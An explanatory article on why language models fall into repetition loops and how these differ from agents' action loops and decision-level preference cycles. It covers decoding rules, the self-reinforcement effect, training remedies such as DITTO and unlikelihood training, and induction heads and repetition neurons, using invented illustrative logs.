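# Repetition loops in language models and cycles among preferred options

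## What is the difference between a repetition loop and a cycle of choices?

A repetition loop is a failure in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces the same words again and again. In a cycle of choices, an agent swaps option A for B, B for C and C for A, each time because it ranks the new option above the old one, and ends where it began. Repetition loops come from how a model predicts text, while cycles of choices come from how an agent ranks its options. But many of today's agents are language models with tools attached, so either cause can produce the same repeating series of steps in a log.

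### From a context to the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts each token from the context, which is all the text it reads at that step, including its own earlier output. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how these models work, gives an example in which the context is "Every effort moves you". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, such as a comma. The program then adds the comma to the context, and the next step starts from the longer text. Generation ends when the model produces a special stop token or meets another stopping rule, such as a length limit.

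Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token, each factor depending on everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The program generates text one token at a time, from left to right. As Sebastian Raschka points out, this procedure does not explicitly check for repetition at the paragraph level.

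Picking a token requires a rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, five candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.73, 0.18, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.003. The ranking stays the same, but the most likely token is now sampled most of the time. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so many systems treat it as greedy decoding.

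How much the decoding rule affects looping depends on how probable the repeated tokens are. Suppose the most likely continuation of a text is a copy of its last sentence, ten tokens long, and each token of the copy has a probability of 0.5, with the alternatives spread as in Raschka's example. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the sentence about once in a thousand tries, sampling at temperature 0.5 about once in twenty-two, and greedy decoding every time. If each token has a probability of 0.99 instead, the rule hardly matters, since even sampling at temperature 1 yields the copy nine times in ten. A model can move from the first case to the second on its own, because each copy of a phrase in the context tends to make the next copy more probable. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls this the self-reinforcement effect.

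Real examples of repetition loops are easy to find in older papers. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They decoded with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations (32 in this case) and favours the most probable. The model wrote that the researchers were from a Mexican university, then repeated the university's name over and over. When they sampled from the full distribution instead, the text drifted into nonsense without looping.

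Newer models can still fall into repetition loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may lead to looping. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores any temperature a developer sets, and its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still lists removing the setting as a migration step. Developers therefore can no longer check a suspected repetition loop in these models by raising the temperature to see whether the repetition stops.

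### From a model to an agent

A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a program called a harness, which carries out some of what the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and queries the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops calling tools, which may take hundreds of calls.

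In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so every call and result stays in the model's context, at least until the text passes a certain length and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, one of the papers that established this way of building agents, give the same idea in symbols. At step t the agent has the context

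cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action, and it picks the next action given that context. Their own addition was to let the model write "thoughts" between actions. A thought changes nothing in the environment. It only joins the context, where it can influence later steps. This matters for anyone reading a log, because the reason an agent states for an action is itself generated text, and the model produced it token by token in the same way as the action. The stated reason may be what led to the action, or it may be the sort of sentence that usually stands before such an action.

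An agent of this kind has feedback at two levels. Each token becomes context for the next token, and each action and its result become context for the next action.

### Three logs

The following three logs are invented. In the ferry log, a user asks a model without tools to describe a small port. In the search log, an agent is looking for a budget file whose name really ends in "xlsx". In the backup log, an agent manages nightly backups and can set the compression to A (fast, large files), B (in between) or C (slow, small files). It starts from A.

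| Step | Ferry log: text | Search log: action and observation | Backup log: action and stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The ferry leaves from the old pier. | find "budget.xls": no such file | A to B: "B saves space and takes barely longer." |
| 2 | The ferry leaves from the old pier. | find "budget.xls": no such file | B to C: "C saves more space and takes barely longer." |
| 3 | The ferry leaves from the old pier. | find "budget.xls": no such file | C to A: "A is much faster, and the disk has room." |
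| 4 | The ferry leaves from the old pier. | find "budget.xls": no such file | A to B: "B saves space and takes barely longer." |
| 5 | The ferry leaves from the old pier. | find "budget.xls": no such file | B to C: "C saves more space and takes barely longer." |

The ferry log repeats a string of tokens. The model chose that string only in the weak sense that each token was picked over thousands of others in the vocabulary, based on how probable each was as the next bit of text. The procedure never compares a page that contains the sentence once with a page that contains it five times and takes the better page. Beam search does compare longer stretches, but also by their probability, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable long texts are often generic and repetitive, quite unlike what people write.

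In the search log, the agent repeats an action and gets the same observation each time. At every step, it could instead have tried another ending, listed the folder or asked the user. A reader can't tell from these five lines whether it considered any of these alternatives.

In the backup log, by contrast, no two neighbouring actions are the same. A state of the world repeats instead, because after step 3 the compression is back at A, where it started. Each step at least looks like a choice, since the agent compares the current setting with a new one and has a sensible reason for the change. But the small losses of speed, each negligible by itself, add up to a loss the agent then thinks worth reversing. It could have left the setting alone at any point.

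In a **repetition loop**, a model repeats the same tokens because of how it predicts text. In an **action loop**, an agent repeats an action and gets the same observation, whatever the cause. In a **decision-level cycle**, an agent returns to an earlier state through a series of steps, each of which it preferred to staying in its current state.

"Action loop" describes what an observer sees, while the other two terms include a claim about the cause. Someone reading only the log may therefore suspect one of those causes but can't establish it. An action loop may turn out to be a repetition loop that runs through tool calls, since a tool call is also a string of tokens.

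Software for detecting stuck agents relies on their observable behavior. A simple detector in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) computes a short fingerprint of each tool call with its arguments and reports a loop when the same fingerprint appears twice within a window of W steps. It would flag the search log at step 2. If the window spans at least three steps, it would also flag the backup log at step 4, where "set compression to B" appears for the second time, and so treat both as the same problem. A stricter rule in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on agent testing, requires the same tool with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns. It would flag the search log at step 3 but never the backup log. Neither rule applies to the ferry log, which contains no tool calls.

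### What can lie behind the search log

Under the three-turn rule, the testers found action loops in 12.4 per cent of the samples from one model and 28.9 per cent of those from another. In one example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated a tool call with identical arguments in 30 to 45 per cent of task instances on two question-answering datasets when it planned step by step. With a longer planning horizon, the rates were 1.9 and 5.9 per cent. That paper counted single repeats, so many of these cases will have been milder than the loop in the search log.

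The testing report adds that such an agent is unable to process feedback or learn from what it has done. That is one explanation, but the count doesn't establish it, and there are several others:

- **History copying.** The agent may choose an action because similar actions stand in the context, regardless of what it expects the action to achieve. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models and found that recording a failed call together with its error message made the same call more likely. Most of the rise came from the text of the call now standing in the context. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so how far this carries over to leading models is an open question.
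- **An unchanged context.** Some harnesses delete a failed attempt to give the model a clean start. With greedy decoding, the same context produces the same action, and in Gumaan's tests this treatment multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. An agent in this position isn't copying its failure, because it has no record of having failed.
- **A missed observation.** In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent in a simulated household keeps trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that does not contain one. They put this down to the agent failing to take in what it had observed.
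- **The decoding rule.** Yao and colleagues also saw their question-answering agent generate its earlier thoughts and actions again. They suspected greedy decoding, but offered this only as a suspicion.
- **The program around the model.** Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for feedback paths without an effective limit and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. One was a loop that would run for as long as the model kept returning tool calls. These are places in code where an agent could go on without end, and Hou and colleagues did not need to watch one do so. Retry code can even send the same request again without consulting the model.
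- **A reasonable retry.** If the observation had been "server busy", trying again would be what a competent person does. Here the agent does choose the repeated action, on the belief that the next attempt may succeed. The belief can be wrong without anything being odd about what the agent wants.

### Copying could also produce the backup log

The backup log gives a reason for each change, but the model may have copied those reasons from earlier in the log. By step 4 the context contains a complete lap, with three changes and three justifications in a fixed order. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever the length of the phrase. They tested GPT-2 on ordinary text, so the result doesn't prove that agents behave the same way. Still, it is quite possible that a model would copy the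 lap as a unit, reasons included, and print "B saves space" at step 4 because that sentence followed the last time the setting was A.

The first lap is harder to explain by copying, since there is no earlier lap to copy at step 1. But example logs in the prompt could supply the pattern, and so could a menu that lists the settings as A, B, C, if the model chooses them in order and then starts again at the top. The disk may also have been nearly full at steps 1 and 2, and someone may have cleared it before step 3. The agent would then be correct to return to A because conditions had changed, and its choices would involve neither copying nor a cycle in its preferences.

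These distinctions matter even to someone who only wants the agent to stop wasting money, because the remedies differ. A cap on the number of steps will end any of these runs, but it won't help the agent find the budget file. A better record of failures may help an agent that has lost track of what it tried, but an agent that copies its own history may need a record that leaves out the text of the failed call.

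The distinction matters more to someone who reads agent logs as evidence about what capable AI systems will be like. Cyclic preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B and A to C, are the standard example of incoherence in choice theory. A trader could charge an agent with these preferences a little for each swap until it was back where it started, with less money (a money pump). Repeated steps in a log don't by themselves show this incoherence, because copying, a missed error message, an unsuitable decoding rule or a missing limit in the code can also produce them, even in an agent with consistent preferences or a system with no stable preferences at all.

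## Why does repeating a phrase make a language model more likely to repeat it again?

Repetition loops are one form of neural text degeneration, a term from a 2019 paper by Holtzman and colleagues for generated text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. To measure the loops, they had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended in at least three copies of the same phrase.

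| Decoding rule | Texts that end in a loop |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| 40 most probable tokens only, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% |

Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

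The decoding rule explains only part of the repetition in the table. Greedy decoding takes the token that the model ranks first, so something must make the model rank the repeated token first. The self-reinforcement effect can do this. Holtzman and colleagues found it even with phrases made of randomly sampled tokens, which are likely only because they already appear in the context.

One proposed explanation for repetition is that human text seldom stays highly predictable for long, because people avoid stating the obvious, and a model that scores one word at a time will have trouble capturing this. That may well be why the most probable text is so unlike human text, but it doesn't explain why the tenth copy of a phrase should be more probable than the second.

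### Up to a hundred copies of one sentence

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Jin Xu and colleagues measured how the probability of a sentence rises as it is repeated. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. Then they repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability it gave each token in every copy. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

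For the n-th repeat of a sentence with L tokens, they computed three measures:

- The average token probability, TPₙ = (1/L) Σₗ P(xₙ,ₗ | all the text before it), where xₙ,ₗ is the l-th token of that repeat.
- The rate of increase, IPₙ, which is the share of the L tokens whose probability is higher than it was in the original sentence.
- The winner rate, WRₙ, which is the share of tokens whose probability has risen and which are now also the most probable choice. These are the tokens that greedy decoding would pick.

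They averaged the measures over 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikitext-103 itself, a collection of books, and strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of its tokens in all three collections. With more copies, all three measures rose almost continuously and then levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. When Xu and colleagues split the Wikitext sentences into five groups by initial probability, the more probable groups again reached higher levels.

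This last result helps explain why greedy decoding does so badly. It produces highly probable sentences, which have the strongest self-reinforcement. Sampling produces less probable sentences on average, so repeating them raises their probability less. It also gives the model a chance to leave the repetition at every token.

In the human-written corpus, only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeat the sentence before them. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the model's behaviour, which is a fair comparison for a first repetition but less clearly so for a tenth. A text that already contains nine copies of a sentence is probably a song, a list or a broken web page, so a tenth copy may be the best guess. Likewise, a reader who has just seen "I love oranges" would also think "oranges" more likely once a second sentence had begun "I love". Part of the self-reinforcement effect could therefore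 be sensible prediction of strange text. But the model wrote the strange text itself, and the prediction procedure uses that output as evidence about what comes next, just as it would use any other text.

### Training the effect away

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the effect, with a method they named DITTO. They picked sentences from the training corpus, repeated each until it filled the model's maximum input, and trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the last. The loss for token l in copy n is

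L = −log(1 − |P(xₙ,ₗ) − λ · P(xₙ₋₁,ₗ)|)

where each probability depends on all the text before the token, and training holds the second one fixed. The loss is smallest when the probability in the new copy is λ times the probability in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next, then 0.2, then 0.1. Half of the fine-tuning consisted of ordinary training on normal text.

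Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences in the model's output fell from 14.50 to 2.85 per cent. Duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.20 to 22.00 per cent, still far above the 1.10 per cent in human text. The model also became slightly better at predicting real text. When the researchers repeated the copying test, the three measures now dropped quickly as copies accumulated.

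The results depended on the details of the training. In one variant, the loss was zero whenever a copy's probability fell below the target, and the model learned to push that probability close to zero after a single copy. This made its text worse, because writers need to repeat some things. In another variant, Xu and colleagues trained on repetitive passages of at most 150 tokens. The effect disappeared in short passages but gradually returned in longer ones.

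The same comparison included unlikelihood training, a method from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) that directly lowers the probability of unwanted repeats. In its strongest form, it reduced duplicate sentences to 0.05 per cent, well below DITTO's figure, though the text often had little to do with the prompt. Yet in the copying test, the three measures still rose with each copy. So a model can show the self-reinforcement effect even if it hardly ever loops. It presumably avoids loops because it rarely writes the first copies that would trigger the effect.

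DITTO worked much less well when another group tested it. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, also used Wikitext-103 and greedy decoding, but found that DITTO reduced duplicate four-word sequences only from 32.64 to 28.34 per cent, whereas Xu and colleagues had seen them halve. The two groups used different models and prompt lengths, and it's hard to say which difference was responsible.

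### How long a loop lasts

How long a loop lasts depends on how close the probabilities of the repeated tokens get to 1. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase, and the probability of each token has levelled off at p. The chance of one more complete copy is q = p¹⁰, and the model will produce q / (1 − q) more copies on average before it writes something else.

| Probability of each token | Chance of another copy | Average number of further copies | Chance of at least 20 more |
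| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.5 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 9.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 99 | 0.82 |

Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the loop about ten times as long, even though the change looks tiny on a plot. This arithmetic counts only exact copies. Real loops often include small changes, and Xu and colleagues show outputs in which the same sentence returns with a new year or a stray marker.

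If the chance of leaving never falls below some fixed floor ε, the chance of still being in the loop after n rounds is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. That shrinks to zero, so the loop ends with certainty, however small ε is. If the chance of leaving keeps shrinking, the outcome depends on how fast. Write rₙ for the chance of leaving in round n, given that the model is still in the loop. The chance of never leaving is the product

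(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) …

If no rₙ equals 1, this product is zero when the sum of all the rₙ is infinite and positive when the sum is finite.

Suppose the chance of leaving the loop is 1/2 in the first round and halves every round after that. These chances add up to 1, and multiplying together the chances of staying in each round shows that the loop would go on forever in about 29 per cent of cases. Now suppose the chance of leaving shrinks more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. These chances have an infinite sum. The chance of still being in the loop after n rounds is exactly 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, so the loop is certain to end, but the average number of copies is infinite.

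The same mathematics determines whether a model's text is certain to end, although the stop token is only one of many tokens that can break a loop. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a sequence model as "tight" if infinitely long texts have a total probability of zero. A model is tight if the probability of the stop token has a lower bound that depends only on the length of the text and doesn't shrink too fast. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example in which the stop probability at step t falls toward zero like 1/(t + 1), yet the text still ends with probability 1.

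In actual language models, the chance of leaving a loop has a floor above zero, at least when a program samples from the full distribution. A model with a limited context and a finite vocabulary can face only a finite number of contexts, and every token has a probability above zero in each of them. The floor is the chance of leaving in the context where leaving is least likely. It may be so small that the output always reaches its length limit before the model leaves the loop.

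Nucleus sampling can remove any chance of leaving a loop. With p = 0.95, a token with probability 0.99 makes up the whole nucleus, so the program always draws it. The ten-token loop that would last another 9.5 copies under full sampling would then never end, as long as the probabilities stay that high. Since nucleus sampling can't leave such a loop, it probably has a low loop rate in the table of Holtzman and colleagues because it rarely enters one.

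### Why greedy decoding must end up in a cycle, and why that isn't the explanation

Even without the self-reinforcement effect, greedy decoding must eventually loop if the model reads only the last W tokens and never produces the stop token. The next token then depends only on the current window. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only Vᵂ possible windows, so some window must recur after at most Vᵂ steps. The text then continues exactly as it did the first time, and so repeats forever.

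The argument is valid, but it doesn't explain the loops people see, because those start far too soon. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows. Even if each new window were effectively random, the first repeated window would take about the square root of that number of steps, or 10²³⁵⁰, whereas GPT-2 loops within 200 tokens. The argument also doesn't establish the length of the cycle, which could be longer than all the text ever written.

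In a short loop, the original prompt is still in the context window, so each repetition changes the context by adding another copy of the phrase. A model could stop after the seventh copy, as a person would. The self-reinforcement effect is one explanation for why it keeps producing the same tokens even though the context changes.

The finite-window argument has some force when the window is very small. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) let 17 existing models see only the last two tokens. Starting from each of 96 random pairs, the program repeatedly added the most probable next token. In eight of the models, at least 30 per cent of the starts ended with the same single token repeating. In companion work on six models, Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, and in four of them no start ended with a single token repeating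 any more. Sixteen tokens is still a tiny context, so this effect is unlikely to account for loops in ordinary use.

### Where the tendency comes from

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, took the idea of a small window to its limit. In their main model, each word depends only on the word before it. They define the inflow of a word j as the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word i:

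inflow(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i)

A word has high inflow if many other words lead to it. Text that leaves such a word soon returns to it and can then take the same route again. Fu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average probability of repetition, and the bound grows with inflow. In the extreme case, greedy decoding, each word has exactly one successor, so the text must cycle as soon as any word recurs. To reduce repetition, Fu and colleagues merged common high-inflow pairs into single tokens.

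This account explains how a text can return to a word, but not self-reinforcement. If the next word depends only on the current one, the hundredth copy of a phrase is exactly as probable as the second. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with longer memories, assuming that these deviate from the simple model by small random amounts that average zero. The rise that Xu and colleagues measured doesn't fit this assumption, because it is a growing deviation in one direction.

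Later tests also cast doubt on inflow as a cause. In Vera Zúñiga's study, the tokens where the texts ended up were in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison. But common words have high inflow because they are common. When these tokens were compared with the 50 tokens closest to them in frequency, their inflow stood out in only one of the 13 models.

Welleck and colleagues blame the training objective instead. Developers normally train language models to maximise the likelihood of human text, one token at a time, and Welleck and colleagues see two flaws in this. First, training improves the probabilities of all possible next tokens and gives little special weight to which one is most likely, although greedy decoding uses only that one. Second, training never involves the model's own output, so small errors can build up once the model continues its own text.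 In their tests, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in greedily decoded text were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text.

A build-up of errors can't fully explain the repetition, though, because the model predicts repeated words too often even before it has written anything of its own. In the same paper, Welleck and colleagues gave the model human text and had it predict only the next word. Its top choice was one of the previous 128 words 62 per cent of the time, while the real next word was one of them 49 per cent of the time.

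Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

−Σ log(1 − P(c | context))

The sum runs over unwanted tokens c, such as words that already appear in the context and are not the correct next word. The loss grows as these tokens become more probable. The comparison with DITTO showed that training with this loss makes the model repeat itself less.

Li and colleagues think the objective is a superficial explanation and the training text is the cause. They took five collections of text, including court opinions and medical papers, sorted the text in each by how often pairs of adjacent words recur, and split it into six parts with equal numbers of words. They then trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

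To test whether the correlation was causal, the researchers hid 60 per cent of the repeated word sequences from the model's attention, the mechanism through which it uses earlier words, during training on the full Wikitext-103. Repeated word pairs in the output fell from 47.05 to 9.78 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens only reduced the figure to 38.33 per cent. The model with hidden repeats was still trained to maximise likelihood, the standard objective, so that objective doesn't produce heavy repetition on its own.

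Human writers almost never repeat a sentence, but they repeat words and names all the time. Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated word pairs in Wikitext-103. Nearly half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter related to the text's subject, and the rest came from fixed expressions such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from a trained model, the probability of the words related to the subject dropped noticeably, while the probability of the others did not change.

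Language models probably learn to repeat phrases because human text often repeats itself. An article that has mentioned a crater once will probably mention it again, so a model can predict text better by raising the probability of what it has already seen. It learns to do this in training, partly through attention heads called induction heads. Human authors stop repeating themselves when they have nothing to add, but the rule the model learns has no such limit. When Li and colleagues suppressed the rule, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose from 21.98 to 28.26.

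On this view, the training objective and the data are compatible explanations. Copying helps predict text full of recurring words, and training for likelihood teaches the model to do what helps prediction. Changing either the objective or the data reduces repetition. Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies work because they penalise repetition in the data, but their evidence for this is weaker. One of those remedies, ScaleGrad, alters training for every word already in the context, and it cut repeated pairs from 47.05 to 12.49 per cent. The figure was 17.53 per cent when ScaleGrad was applied only to actual repeats, and 22.97 per cent when it was applied to a random selection of the same size. Targeting repeats therefore helped, but most of the improvement occurred without it.

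Language models may also repeat themselves partly because they learn to predict repeated words faster than new ones. Guan and Huang (2023) observed this in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, where they trained a small GPT-2 from scratch. Early in training, the model predicted a word that had already appeared in the text at about 90 per cent of positions, and the excess repetition faded slowly. The model was still predicting far too many repeats when its error on unseen text reached its minimum, which is when developers often stop training. Training longer reduced the repetition, but by then the model had memorised its data and its text no longer followed well from the prompt.

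Guan and Huang also trained models on three versions of Wikitext-103 and counted how many of the models' texts fell into loops under greedy decoding. The figure was 60.42 per cent after training on ordinary passages and 96.04 per cent after training on passages made of 30 unrelated sentences. It dropped to 1.67 per cent when the unrelated sentences were chosen so that any five neighbouring ones shared almost no words. Changing only the training text made this large difference, which supports Li and colleagues. Guan and Huang interpret the result slightly differently, suspecting that models loop because they rarely learn how non-repetitive text develops beyond a single sentence. In a related test, their model used about 160 tokens of context to predict repeated words but only about 50 to predict new ones.

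Training text can't be the whole explanation, however. Seven of the models in Vera Zúñiga's study were trained on the same collection, the Pile, and belonged to two families with models of similar sizes. In the two-token test, 43 per cent of the starts ended on a self-repeating token with Pythia-160M, but only 5 per cent did with GPT-Neo-125M. Both are transformers, the standard type of language model, so the difference isn't simply one of architecture. The larger models in both families often reached the same token, a line break, but the Pythia models then stayed on it while the GPT-Neo models moved on. Something besides data and size determines whether a model stays on a token, and the study doesn't identify it. The study has a single author, who notes that the link between this test and loops in generated text is unknown.

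### How often newer models degenerate

Nearly all of these measurements come from models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. Li and colleagues examined two ways in which later models differ, the first of which is size. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but improved little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal under greedy decoding. These results support Holtzman and colleagues' prediction that larger models with the same kind of training would be unlikely to solve the problem.

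The second is instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of requests and good answers. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, tuning on a dataset with little repetition reduced repeated word pairs from 47.79 to 15.08 per cent. Tuning on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikitext-103 raised them to 54.10 per cent. The reduction therefore apparently came from the content of the examples, not from learning to follow instructions alone.

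Degeneration rates for current models are hard to find. The clearest recent ones come from *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a company that builds small models for turning scanned pages into text. The company's two models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, degenerated on 0.40 and 0.20 per cent of the pages in its own benchmark, respectively. Cardoso and colleagues trained the models first on correct transcriptions and then on pairs of outputs, with looping outputs as the examples to avoid. The second step lowered the degeneration rate by up to 87.6 per cent, depending on the model.

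A failure rate of 0.20 per cent means 2,000 failed pages in an archive of a million. Looping requests also slow down other requests, because they usually run until they hit the length limit and take up memory that the others need. In some of the company's tests, a single looping request nearly doubled the computing time for a whole set.

These rates don't transfer easily to a general chatbot or an agent. In transcription, the page largely determines what the model writes, and Holtzman and colleagues noted that repetition is less of a problem in such tasks. Loops could therefore be more common in open-ended writing. On the other hand, leading models are far larger, and their developers may train against loops in ways they haven't described. These developers don't appear to publish comparable rates. Google's warning about looping in Gemini 3 shows that the problem persisted, but it doesn't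 include a rate. Reasoning models also write out long working before they answer, which gives them much more text in which a loop can start.

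## What inside the network carries out the repetition?

When Li and colleagues hid most repeated word sequences from a model's attention during training, the model repeated itself far less. Attention is therefore the obvious place to look for the mechanism behind repetition loops. Several groups have searched for the parts involved and switched some off to see whether the repetition stops. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour.

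A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, whose units (neurons) work on one token at a time. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates by adding its results. The model then converts the last token's final list into a score for each possible next token.

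### How an induction head copies

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If the context is A B C A B, the head finds the earlier B and raises the probability of C. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how an induction head relies on a second head in an earlier layer.

1. The earlier head copies information from each token into the token after it. The C in third place now carries a mark that amounts to "came after B".
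2. The induction head works on the final B. It finds the token with the mark "came after B", which is the C, and copies it into the prediction. C becomes more likely as the next token.

The second step depends on the marks from the first, which fits the finding that models built only from attention heads develop induction heads with two layers but not with one. If the program now outputs C, the circuit can make A more likely, because A followed the earlier C, and then B, and then C again.

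Each further copy also gives the induction head another place to attend to. The weights that a head assigns to all the tokens in its context add up to 1, so more matching tokens can take a larger share. Suppose 200 tokens of ordinary text precede m copies of a ten-token phrase. For each token the model predicts in the next copy, every earlier copy contains one match and nine other tokens. If the head gives a match 50 times the weight of any other token, the matches together receive the share

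a(m) = 50m / (50m + 9m + 200)

This is 19 per cent after one copy, 31 per cent after two and 63 per cent after ten, and it never exceeds 85 per cent. It rises and then levels off, much like the probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured when they repeated a sentence up to 100 times. But these numbers are invented, and a real model has hundreds of heads that affect one another.

The same circuit also helps a model reproduce a surname or variable name that appeared earlier, and it may help with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts the early evidence from small models with one to three layers. Induction heads emerged in training at about the time the models became better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and removing the heads reduced this advantage. The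 paper also examines whether a different type, function-vector heads, explains in-context learning instead, so induction heads may account for only part of it. Deleting induction heads to stop loops still risks damaging useful abilities.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

Some neurons, as well as attention heads, react to repetition. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) searched for neurons that become more active once a text starts to repeat. They collected 1,000 texts that had started to loop from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, and compared every neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. Activation rose a lot in only a small number of neurons, and in the strongest of these it kept rising as the repetition continued. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second,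 smaller group in the middle of the network.

Hiraoka and Inui tested whether the neurons cause repetition by taking 100 new looping texts per model and setting the neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons did. They conclude that these neurons are responsible for roughly 30 per cent of the problem and ask what causes the other 70. But the causes can't be divided up quite this way, because a loop with two sufficient causes continues when only one of them is removed.

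They also raised the activation of these neurons in texts that had not been looping. More of the texts began to repeat, though raising the activation of random neurons also produced many loops. In one example, Gemma-2B finished the sentence it was writing and then reproduced passages from before the intervention, which looks more like copying from the context than getting stuck on a word.

The locations of repetition neurons and induction heads match only partly, though one might expect a closer match if the neurons simply passed on the heads' output. In Gemma-2B, both had two peaks across the layers, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment between the two in the Pythia and LLaMA models.

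### Switching off heads and neurons together

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) intervened on both kinds of component, mainly in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They identified induction heads by feeding the model random strings of 50 tokens, each repeated four times, and measuring how strongly each head attended to the matching positions in earlier copies.

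The main test was a set of five classification tasks. In one, the prompt shows ten sequences of letters, each with a label. Sequences with a pattern, such as XHXH, have the label "Foo", and random ones, such as ZEWF, have "Bar". The model must then label an eleventh sequence. Recall is the share of patterned sequences that the model labels correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Components switched off | Drop in recall across the five tasks |
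| --- | --- |
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| These heads and the last-layer neurons together | above 0.90 in three tasks, at most 0.96 |

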